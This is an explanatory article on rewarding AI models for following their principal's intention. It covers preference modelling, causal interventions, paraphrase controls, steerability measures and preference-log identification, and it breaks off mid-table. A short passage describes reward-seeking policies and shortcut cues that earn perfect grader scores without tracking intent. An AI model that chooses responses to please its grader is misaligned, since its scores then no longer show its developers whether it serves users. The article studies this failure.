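# Rewarding AI models for tracking what their principal intends

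## What it means for a model to follow an intention

An AI model's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts on behalf of, such as someone typing into a chat window or a company that has built a product on the model. The principal's *intention* is what they want a response to achieve, and it determines which responses they would endorse. Developers train models to give responses their principals would endorse, and mostly they succeed. But a model can give the right response without its behaviour depending on what the principal wants. Training may have taught it only that a certain kind of request nearly always calls for a certain kind of answer, in which case it will keep giving that answer when a principal wants something else.

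One remedy is for the developer to change the principal's intention, keep everything else in the case fixed, as in a controlled experiment, and reward the model when its behaviour changes to match. The goal behind this remedy, faithfulness to human intent, is now official policy at OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it "the foundation of this approach" in its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave.

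### Policies, rewards and pairwise preferences

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that supplies the training methods here, a *policy* is a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how this definition applies to language models. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and an episode is one prompt with one response. The policy is therefore the model itself, which gives each prompt x a distribution π(y | x) over responses y. Training adjusts the model to raise the average *reward*, a number assigned to each response, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

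The reward has to come from somewhere, and the *grader* is whatever process assigns it. A test suite that runs the model's code can be a grader, and so can a person or a second model acting as judge. For tasks where nobody can write down a test, developers often use a *reward model*. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a model that gives every response a score r(x, y) in such a way that the scores account for the choices. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, for the statistics of paired comparisons, links the two:

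P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, as Lambert notes. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over the recorded choices, where y_c is the response the person chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The developer then trains the policy against the fitted scores.

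### Where the intention enters

The Bradley-Terry formula takes a prompt and two responses as inputs, but not the intention of the person asking. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a gap. It cites studies in which human annotators agree on only about 65% of such comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Some of that disagreement is presumably carelessness, but much of it seems to come from annotators assuming different contexts. The better answer to a medical question depends on whether a doctor is asking, and the better answer to an etiquette question depends on the country. Pitis and colleagues borrow a term from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Most of the judgements that go into a reward model are non-basic, because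 an added fact about the user can reverse the preference.

Their *intent-utility formalism* repairs this with four ingredients: a set of intentions, a set of prompts, a set of responses, and a utility function u(i, y) that gives a number to each pairing of an intention i with a response y. Preference then depends on the intention:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | i) = σ( u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂) ).

The prompt has dropped out of the utility altogether. It returns as evidence. A user with intention i picks some prompt x, but users with other intentions might have picked the same words, so a reader of x can at best form a distribution p(i | x) over what the user wants. In the authors' terms the prompt is a partial specification of the intention. The value of a response given only the prompt is its average utility over the intentions that the prompt leaves open:

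u(x, y) = Σ p(i | x) · u(i, y), summed over intentions i.

This average is an ideal that ordinary preference training does not compute. In effect, the training combines people's hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that can neglect a minority with unusual wants.

### An inspection report with two possible readers

Suppose a principal gives a model an inspection report and asks for a shorter version. Under intention P, the short version is for an auditor and must keep the figures, while under intention Q, it is for a public notice and must drop them. A response has utility 1 if it matches the intention and 0 otherwise, so u(P, keep) = u(Q, drop) = 1 and u(P, drop) = u(Q, keep) = 0.

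An intention is *stated* if the prompt gives it and *latent* if it does not. "Shorten this for the auditor, who will check the figures" states the intention. "Shorten this" alone leaves it latent, so the model has to rely on other context, such as an earlier message about Thursday's audit or an attached template for a noticeboard. Sometimes there is no such context. If the model also can't ask, the best any policy can do is guess the more likely reader, and it would be unfair to count a wrong guess as a failure to follow the intention.

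For latent intentions, a grader (or a reward model) can go wrong in two places, and Pitis and colleagues prove a bound that keeps them apart. Write Δᵢ for the true difference in utility between two responses under intention i, and Δ̂ᵢ for the reward model's estimate of it; likewise p and p̂ for the true and estimated probabilities of each intention given the prompt. Then

total error ≤ Σ p(i | x) · |Δᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ| + Σ |Δ̂ᵢ| · |p(i | x) − p̂(i | x)|.

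The left-hand sum is the error from misjudging what a known reader needs, and the right-hand sum is the error from misjudging who the reader is. For example, a bare "shorten this" might come from auditors' clients 95% of the time, while a reward model that is exactly right about each reader's needs treats the two kinds of reader as equally likely. The true advantage of keeping the figures is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the model's estimate is zero. The whole error of 0.90 is in the right-hand sum, so more examples of good auditor summaries would not reduce it.

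OpenAI wants models to read latent intentions to some extent. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgement in situations that the instructions don't explicitly address. The Spec also sets a limit, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. Here, a latent intention is an aim that the principal has but did not write down, which excludes aims that the model thinks they ought to have.

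A model can register an intention correctly and still not act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested six open models, of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, but the lead-in conveys that the sender wants either recognition or criticism. In all six models, a simple classifier reading the internal activations could tell the two wishes apart perfectly when they were stated. Its accuracy was 87% to 95% when they were only implied, although the wording was more revealing in those cases. Yet three of the models respected the wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time. These are small models and one narrow contrast, and Kwon does not treat the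 split as a general rule about model size. But the result is enough to show why a claim that a model follows an intention has to be about what the model does, rather than what information it holds internally.

### Seeing and setting

Whether the model's behaviour depends on the intention is a causal question, which records of ordinary use are poorly suited to answer. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone steps in and makes x occur. For example, a shop cannot tell from its sales data what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers were also reacting to the circumstances surrounding earlier price rises. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an *intervention*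 as setting a variable to a constant instead of letting its usual rule determine it. The variable's usual causes then no longer affect it, while the rest of the system works as before.

Suppose that, in the logs, a model keeps the figures in reports for auditors and drops them from public notices. It may be tracking the intended reader, or it may be responding to something else that differs between the requests, since clients who write for auditors might also write more formally, attach spreadsheets and send longer reports. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the same difficulty in preference data, where users' objectives shape both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer (confounding), and some combinations may hardly occur (a lack of overlap). An intervention on the intention separates the two explanations by changing only the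 intended reader in a request and keeping the report, attachments and other phrasing the same.

Pearl insists that passive observation alone cannot answer a question about intervention, however much data there is. Adding assumptions about what causes what can sometimes make an answer possible, and much of statistics does this. Unlike the shopkeeper, the developer of a training set writes the cases and can write in the other intention. This changes the intention that the case describes and that the grader scores against, though no principal actually changes their mind.

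### Two demands on the policy

A policy that follows the principal's intention must change its behaviour when the intention changes, if the two intentions call for different responses. It must also behave the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the inspector's name, the greeting, or whether the request says "shorten" or "condense". *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that turn plain-language requests into actions, allows a user's prompt to be edited either to express an alternative intent or to describe the same intent differently. The agent should act differently if an edit replaces the auditor with the public, but not if it only rewords the request and keeps the auditor.

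To follow an intention, a policy must change its choice when the intention changes and keep it when only irrelevant details change. A policy that always keeps the figures meets only the second requirement. A policy that changes its choice after every edit meets only the first, because it responds to a new inspector's name as well as to a new reader.

A policy can get a high average reward without tracking the intention. Suppose 95% of the training cases have intention P, which calls for keeping the figures, and the rest are public notices, which call for leaving them out. A policy that always keeps the figures earns 0.95 on average, and one that tracks the intention perfectly earns 1.00. A flawless optimiser with unlimited cases would find the better policy, but real optimisers are imperfect and training cases are limited. Tracking improves the reward in only one case out of twenty, and a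 random batch of twenty cases contains no public notice about 36% of the time. Reward may even fall at first as a policy learns to track. A policy that has partly learned to tell the readers apart, and gets each of them right 94% of the time, earns 0.94, which is less than it would earn by ignoring the reader.

A perfect average can also be misleading. Suppose every request for a public notice in the training data contains the word "website", and no request for an auditor does. A policy that drops the figures whenever that word appears would score 1.00, but it would wrongly drop them when a client mentions that an auditor will download the summary from the company's website. Ten times as many cases from the same source would not expose the problem, because the word and the intention go together in all of them.

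Tests of graders show the same masking. Pitis and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, as a judge of which response people would prefer. On a standard benchmark where context seldom changes the answer, it was right 85.4% of the time without the context and 86.0% with it, so a good score there reveals almost nothing about whether the judge uses context. They also built pairs of cases in which changing the context reverses the preference. On those, it was right 50.2% of the time without the context and 90.1% with it. A smaller judge, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, agreed with people's preferences in ordinary chat comparisons 72.7% of the time. When the researchers told it to rate bad responses higher, it still agreed with people's preferences 69.8% of the time.

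*Omni-Reward* (2025) splits its test cases by whether the stated criteria agree with the preference the judge model shows without them. Where the two conflicted, accuracy was lower by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and by 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A test set of mostly agreeing cases would have hidden most of that drop, much as the auditors' 95% hides a policy that never drops a figure. Even when a grader scores every inspection report correctly, a score of 1.00 doesn't show that a policy follows the intention, because a policy that chooses its responses by what it expects the grader to reward (*reward-seeking*) would also earn 1.00.

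## Measuring whether behaviour changes with the intention

Before training a model to follow intentions, a developer needs to know how far it follows them already. The basic measure is *intention sensitivity*, the change in the probability of a behaviour when the developer changes the intention and holds everything else fixed. Writing Pr for probability, since P already names an intention,

S = Pr(behaviour | do(P)) − Pr(behaviour | do(Q)).

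For the inspection report, the behaviour is keeping the figures. The developer runs the model many times on the same report, because its output is partly random, and names the auditor as the reader in half of the runs and the public in the other half. A policy that follows the intention perfectly has S = 1, and one that ignores it has S = 0. A negative S means the model tends to do the opposite of what the principal wants.

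Suppose the model keeps the figures in 45 of 50 runs for the auditor and in 38 of 50 for the public. The estimate is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.074.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about −0.005 to 0.285, so the intended reader may have no effect on the model's behaviour, or an effect twice as large as estimated. If the same rates hold over 400 runs for each reader, the interval narrows to about 0.09 to 0.19, and the edit almost certainly has a weak effect.

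Those intervals cover only the model's randomness on one report. Even 800 runs on that report don't show how the model behaves on others, so it is better to divide the runs among many reports, take the difference within each, and compute the error from the spread of those differences. The spread also shows how consistent the model is across reports, since an average of 0.14 could come from S = 0.14 on every report, or from S = 0.64 on half of them and −0.36 on the rest.

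Different pairs of rates can also give the same S. The model in the example fails the auditor in 10% of runs and the public in 76%. A model that keeps the figures 57% of the time for the auditor and 43% for the public has the same S of 0.14, but it fails each reader in 43% of runs. A developer would want to fix these two models differently, so it makes sense to report both rates with S.

### Subtracting the effect of rewording

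Even a precise estimate shows only that the edit changed the behaviour. The edit changed both the reader and some of the wording, and models react to wording. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small language models, keeps the question and answer format fixed and varies only the opening instruction line. This rules out the question as the source of any difference, but the instruction's meaning and wording still change together.

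*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of changing a prompt's meaning from the effect of changing its wording by adding a second edit that changes about as many words but keeps the meaning the same. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of a gender effect.

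Some answers would change even without an edit. A model that keeps the figures in 90% of its runs gives different results in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of runs. Yang and colleagues found that comparing an edit with repeated runs of the original prompt is not enough. They repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models made triage decisions about patients. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than the model's own run-to-run variation, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with a paraphrase. Across all their measures, 5 of 120 tests reached significance, all for the smaller model and for an edit that added exclamations and other colourful language.

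The size of the paraphrase matters too. The smaller model reversed its answer about whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when the paraphrase changed 5% of the text, and in 14% of cases when it changed 60%. A developer who replaces one word to change the reader should therefore compare that edit with a paraphrase that is similarly small.

For the inspection report, the control could be a request that says "audit team" where the original says "auditor". If the model keeps the figures in 344 of 400 runs with this wording, or 86%, the rewording has lowered the rate by 0.04. That leaves 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10 as the effect of changing the reader, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.15. But this subtraction is the same as comparing the reworded auditor request with the public one (0.86 − 0.76), so the result depends on which rewording the developer chose. If the rewording had raised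 the rate to 0.94, the same calculation would have given 0.18. A safer method is to write several versions of each request, average over them, and check that the gap between the two readers is large compared with the spread among versions for the same reader.

A control this strict could hide real effects. Yang and colleagues checked by making the same gender swap and then asking whether the patient was male. The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase, so the method does detect large effects. Small effects are harder to see in counts of changed answers. When Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the model was so sure of most answers that the swap reversed only 0.7 percentage points more of them than a paraphrase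 did. It is better to compare the probabilities of each answer where the developer can see them. Developers often can't get these from closed models, and a whole summary has no short list of possible answers, so counting runs is often the only option. A paraphrase may also shift the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict, so an effect no larger than the paraphrase's may still be real.

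### Reward models without the question, or with the wrong one

Reward models need the same test, because a policy can hardly learn to track an intention that doesn't affect its reward. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong et al., 2025) uses the simplest version, which is to delete the request. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a reward model from the Skywork family selected the one it scored highest. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 67.4% when the reward model was given the problem with the solutions, and 67.2% when it was given only the solutions. Without selection, accuracy was 64.4%, so selection kept nearly all of its benefit when the problem was removed.

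Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that their comprehension of the problem is overstated. The second conclusion seems too strong, because another experiment in the same paper shows that a reward model's choices can depend on which problem it is given. A Llama-based reward model choosing among eight solutions scored 35.2% with the right problem, 32.2% with no problem, and 24.0% with a wrong one, which was slightly worse than the 24.8% for no selection.

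Deletion probably had so little effect because a worked solution reveals most of the problem it solves. The candidates were also all attempts at the same problem, so none of them would have been the best answer to a different one. With inspection reports, by contrast, the summary without figures is a poor answer for the auditor but a good one for the public, so changing the reader in the request tests whether the grader would prefer the other summary, while deleting the reader tests whether the grader needs to be told who the reader is.

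Newer, general-purpose reward models give similar results. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) kept responses fixed, replaced their prompts, and rescored them with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under an unrelated prompt, a response's score fell by more than 3 standard deviations on average in five of the models and by 1.1 in the sixth, Tulu 3. Under a prompt for a related task, it fell by 1.1 to 2.6. In the rewording control, paraphrases of the original prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores, so these models' scores depend much more on the task in the prompt than on its wording. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, responses to the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores, both from the reward models and from two current models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. This fits the idea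 that a response carries a good deal of information about the request behind it.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that several reward models ranked a sentence that followed from its context above an unrelated one in 87% to 95% of pairs. Among the highly ranked models, the only exceptions were the three that most strongly avoided stereotypes. Training these models to avoid stereotypes may have had the side effect of making them less attentive to context.

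But an unrelated prompt is an easy test because it makes the response off-topic, whereas both summaries of the inspection report are on topic for any reader. A harder test is whether changing the context reverses the grader's preference, as in the pairs that Pitis and colleagues built.

Comparing one response's score under two prompts can also mislead, because a change of prompt can shift the scores of all responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a person's race, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that *Poolwise* also covers. Responses that a model had written for the white version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the black one, but responses written for the black version also scored 0.153 higher under the white one. Most of the difference is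 therefore a shift of about 0.24 in favour of the white version that every response receives, which grows by about 0.09 for responses written for the white version and shrinks by about 0.09 for those written for the black version.

Only the bonus matters to a training method that compares responses to the same prompt, because a shift common to all of them cancels. For race the bonus is an unwanted bias, whereas a grader for the inspection report needs exactly this kind of tailoring. The quantity to measure is therefore a difference of differences,

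D = [r(x_P, keep) − r(x_P, drop)] − [r(x_Q, keep) − r(x_Q, drop)],

where x_P and x_Q are the requests for the auditor and for the public. Random prompt swaps like those in *Poolwise* roughly cancel the common shifts when averaged over many prompts, but a single pair of requests gives no such protection. A large D is still not sufficient. If the grader prefers the summary with figures by 3 points for the auditor and by 1 point for the public, D is 2 and the grader is wrong about every public notice.

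### Moving too little and moving the wrong thing

The behaviour measured so far is either present or absent, so S would be a perfect 1 even if a model dropped the figures for the public, as it should, but also made the summary twice as long. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure such changes by treating a text as a point in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They compute each dimension from the text with a formula and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. When a model is asked to rewrite a text, the original is at z₀, the goal is z*, and the model's version is at ẑ.

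The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*, and it has two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. It is high when the model moves too little or too far. The *side effect* score is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the model actually moved.

Suppose a client wants the inspection report to be 0.4 shorter on this scale and equally formal. The model makes it 0.3 shorter and 0.3 more formal. Its miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so its side effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

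Chang and colleagues gave models 64 source texts with 32 goals each, in prompts that named the attributes to change and told the model to change nothing else. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved, and the best Llama model still had a median of 0.718, equivalent to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. GPT, Qwen3 and o3-mini showed the same pattern. Models tended to make a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read, and Llama 3.3 had a larger error on requests that went against this association (0.535) than on requests that matched it (0.404).

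They also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with the steering error as a penalty, in a simpler space of reading difficulty and formality. Average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. Side effects started low partly because the untrained model copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Penalising only side effects or only miscalibration made the other worse. Penalising side effects alone cut them to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463, and penalising miscalibration alone more than doubled side effects.

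Before training, side effects were worse when a request asked for reading difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions than when it asked for them to move together. Training nearly closed this gap, mainly because side effects got worse for requests to move the two together. The score for those requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two independently, but that interpretation needs a closer look given how the gap closed.

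Because the measure divides side effects by the distance moved, a text left untouched except for one tiny side effect gets the worst possible score. Readability and formality formulas also miss most of what a principal cares about, including whether the figures in a report are still there. The newest language models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, date from 2025, so the levels it measured may well be lower in current models. The finding that larger models reduced miscalibration much more readily than side effects will probably hold for longer.

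### Familiar scenes and new instructions

Conflicts between a trained habit and an instruction are unusually easy to see in robots. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements, and developers usually fine-tune them on a few tasks per scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps the simulated scenes of an existing benchmark, LIBERO, but gives the robot a different, feasible instruction. Its 50 tasks fall into four groups: objects that were previously in the background, alternative target objects, longer tasks, and objects absent from the fine-tuning data.

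The model π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the original benchmark. On LIBERO-CF, it completed the new instruction in 13.2% of runs and the old trained task in 60.9%. An older model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the new instruction in 0.4% of runs and the old task in 78.6%.

A robot could fail at a new task only because it lacks the skill. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, which π0.5 did in 30.8% of runs. They also removed the trained task's object from the scenes in the first group without changing the instructions. The average success rate of three models doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%. The presence of the familiar object therefore caused much of the failure, although a success rate of 40% suggests that lack of skill was also a problem.

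They also ran the deletion test, which is easier to interpret here than for mathematics. Without an instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the original tasks, because the image alone shows what to do in most of the original scenes. In the one group where many tasks share a single scene, removing the instruction cut success from 98.0% to 10.2%. How much a model appears to need its instruction therefore depends heavily on how much the rest of the input reveals about the task.

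The remedy they propose, *counterfactual action guidance*, uses this comparison while the robot is running. At each step the system computes one action with the instruction and one from vision alone, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_vision + ω · (a_instruction − a_vision).

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy. A larger ω gives the instruction more weight, but too large a value makes the movements inaccurate. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5. If the instruction doesn't change the proposed action, the bracket is zero and no value of ω will help.

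When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a_vision, π0.5's success on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and its completion of the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Guidance evidently suppressed the habit more than it produced the wanted behaviour, since the robot completed neither task in at least 42% of runs, up from at least 26%. On a real robot arm, success rose by more, an average of 17.2 percentage points, but with only ten trials per instruction. With ten trials, a 50% success rate on a single instruction has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81%. Guidance also leaves the underlying policy unchanged. Other robotics researchers have tried changing the policy by training on new instructions for the same scenes.

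## Assigning intentions so that their effect can be identified

A developer who wants to change the policy itself needs training data, and the easiest source is logs of past requests. In these logs, the intention can be correlated with other features of the request. Suppose a model keeps the figures in 90% of requests that come with a spreadsheet and in 30% of those that don't, regardless of the reader. If 80% of requests where the readers are auditors have a spreadsheet, but 20% of requests for public notices do, the model will keep the figures 78% of the time for auditors and 42% of the time for the public. The difference in the logs is 0.36, but the intention sensitivity S is zero.

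### People with different aims write different prompts

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and checked whether age, gender, religion and other characteristics predicted what people asked about. About 11% of these relationships were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did.

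People from different demographic groups still often wrote similar prompts. Of the small groups of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. One group, asking whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious people. But demographics are only a rough stand-in for intentions, and overlap is easy to find for a question that anybody might ask. By contrast, few people would ask for a summary "with totals that match the ledger" unless they were dealing with an auditor.

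A model trained on such data can please people without knowing anything about them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back to compare four models. One had learned from everyone's pooled preferences, and another had also learned a profile of each person from their past ratings. People preferred the personalised model's opening response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers suggest that pooled training can teach a model which preferences go with which types of prompt. A model that relies on this would serve someone poorly if they wrote a familiar type of prompt but wanted something different from most people.

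### Three conditions for learning from recorded choices

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which one can infer from recorded preferences what people would prefer in cases that a developer chooses. They assume that each person has an answer to every comparison a researcher might show them, although the researcher sees only a few of those answers. The answer L(x, y₁, y₂) is 1 if the person would prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. X, Y₁, Y₂ and L are the logged prompt, responses and answer, and I is the person's intention.

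*Consistency* means that the recorded answer is the person's answer to the comparison on record:

L = L(X, Y₁, Y₂).

This fails if the log contains two full summaries but the person's screen cut one of them off before the figures.

*No unobserved confounding* means that, among people with the same intention, preferences are unrelated to the texts they happened to see:

L(x, y₁, y₂) ⊥ (X, Y₁, Y₂) | I = i,

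where ⊥ stands for statistical independence. This fails if the clients who attach spreadsheets for their auditors are mostly engineers, who would want more figures than other clients in any summary. The risk is high when people write their own prompts and then judge the responses.

*Overlap*, or positivity, means that people with each intention have some chance of seeing every prompt with every pair of responses:

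0 < Pr(X = x, Y₁ = y₁, Y₂ = y₂ | I = i) < 1.

This fails if nobody ever asks for a public notice based on a report with a spreadsheet.

If there is no unobserved confounding, the people with intention i who saw a particular comparison would answer it, on average, as everyone with that intention would. Overlap guarantees that such people exist, and consistency means that the log contains their real answers. Therefore

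E[ L(x, y₁, y₂) | I = i ] = E[ L | X = x, Y₁ = y₁, Y₂ = y₂, I = i ],

where E is an average. The left side is what people would prefer if a developer chose the comparison, and the right side is a frequency that the developer can count in the log.

This tells the developer what people with each intention prefer. The developer can attribute a difference in preferences between two groups to their different intentions only if the groups are alike in everything else that affects their preferences.

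Literal overlap is impossible for text, because most reports appear in a log only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, length and tone, accounts for everything in the texts that affects preference. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of these features. This can still fail when some combinations are rare, as in one of their examples, where complete answers are rarely succinct.

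Statisticians often adjust for confounding, which here would mean comparing the two readers separately among requests with spreadsheets and requests without them. But the more variables an analyst adjusts for, the better those variables jointly predict which group each case belongs to, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017). The full text of a request usually reveals its intended reader, so an analyst who adjusts for every word will usually have no matching requests for the other reader to compare it with.

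*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes reducing the text to a representation that keeps enough information to remove the confounding and discards much of the rest. This can help if overlap holds for the few features that matter and seems to fail only because of the other text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this apparent violation from a true one, in which the effect cannot be identified.

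### Only differences within a prompt

Even when all three conditions hold, people's choices reveal only part of the reward. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives

r(x, y₁, i) − r(x, y₂, i) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that a person with intention i prefers y₁. If 95% of people writing for auditors prefer the summary with figures, it leads by log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94. If only 12% of people writing public notices prefer it, its lead is log(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −1.99.

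The choices determine only these leads, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that this constant can differ between prompts, and once the intention is an input, it can also differ between intentions.

The difference of differences D, here about 4.9, does not change. But no recorded choice connects one reader's scores with the other's, so a developer who discards all responses below a fixed score could discard every response for one of the readers.

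### When the intention always matches the prompt type

Suppose every request to write for an auditor comes with a spreadsheet and no request to write a public notice does. One reward model prefers responses with figures when the reader is an auditor, and another prefers them when the request includes a spreadsheet.

| Reader | Spreadsheet | In the log | Choice based on reader | Choice based on spreadsheet |
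|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | Keep figures | Keep figures |
| Public | No | Yes | Drop figures | Drop figures |
| Auditor | No | No | Keep figures | Drop figures |
| Public | Yes | No | Drop figures | Keep figures |

The two models agree on every case in the log, so no training method can use the log alone to determine which is right. Training will produce one of them, or a mixture, depending on what the architecture makes easy to learn. The same ambiguity limits how well a log can be used to identify irrelevant features. Outside knowledge or a second log in which the match is different could still help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, particularly when data come from several environments.

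### Two experiments on weak overlap

If a few cases break the pattern, the effect becomes identifiable in principle, but learning it may take a lot of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses with scores for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and used it to label pairs of responses. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between a response's advantage in truthfulness and its advantage in instruction-following. The reward models were small networks that took text representations from Llama 3 8B as input and learned from the labels without access to the two scores.

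As the correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. These pairs were harder even without a correlation in training, presumably because the two advantages partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. The 6.7-point fall therefore measures the harm from the correlation better than the whole gap between the two kinds of test does.

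The fall has a simple explanation. When one response is better on both qualities, it wins whatever weights the reward gives them, so only conflicting pairs provide information about the weights. If the advantages follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π,

which is 50% when ρ = 0 and about 14% when ρ = 0.9. In a training set of 15,000, that is a drop from 7,500 informative pairs to roughly 2,150. With unlimited data, the remaining pairs would be enough, so the researchers class this as a statistical problem and not a failure of identification. It is also a common one. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, and at 0.6 accuracy on conflicting pairs was already down to 59.7%.

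Their other experiment is closer to the problem of intentions. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged one set of responses for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The prompts also differ, since many in the harmlessness set try to provoke harmful answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) added synthetic labels for each set based on the other set's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore control how often the objective matched the prompt type, from 50% of training cases, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

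They compared three reward models that all take the objective as an input. The base model adds the objective to the representation of the text. The multi-head model processes the text in a shared network and uses a separate output network for each objective. The adversarial model adds another network that predicts the objective from the shared representation, and trains the shared network to make this prediction fail, so that it discards information about the prompt type. The table gives each model's accuracy on test cases where the objective does not match the prompt type, and the adversarial model's accuracy on matching cases for comparison.

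| Matching cases in training | Base, mismatched | Multi-head, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

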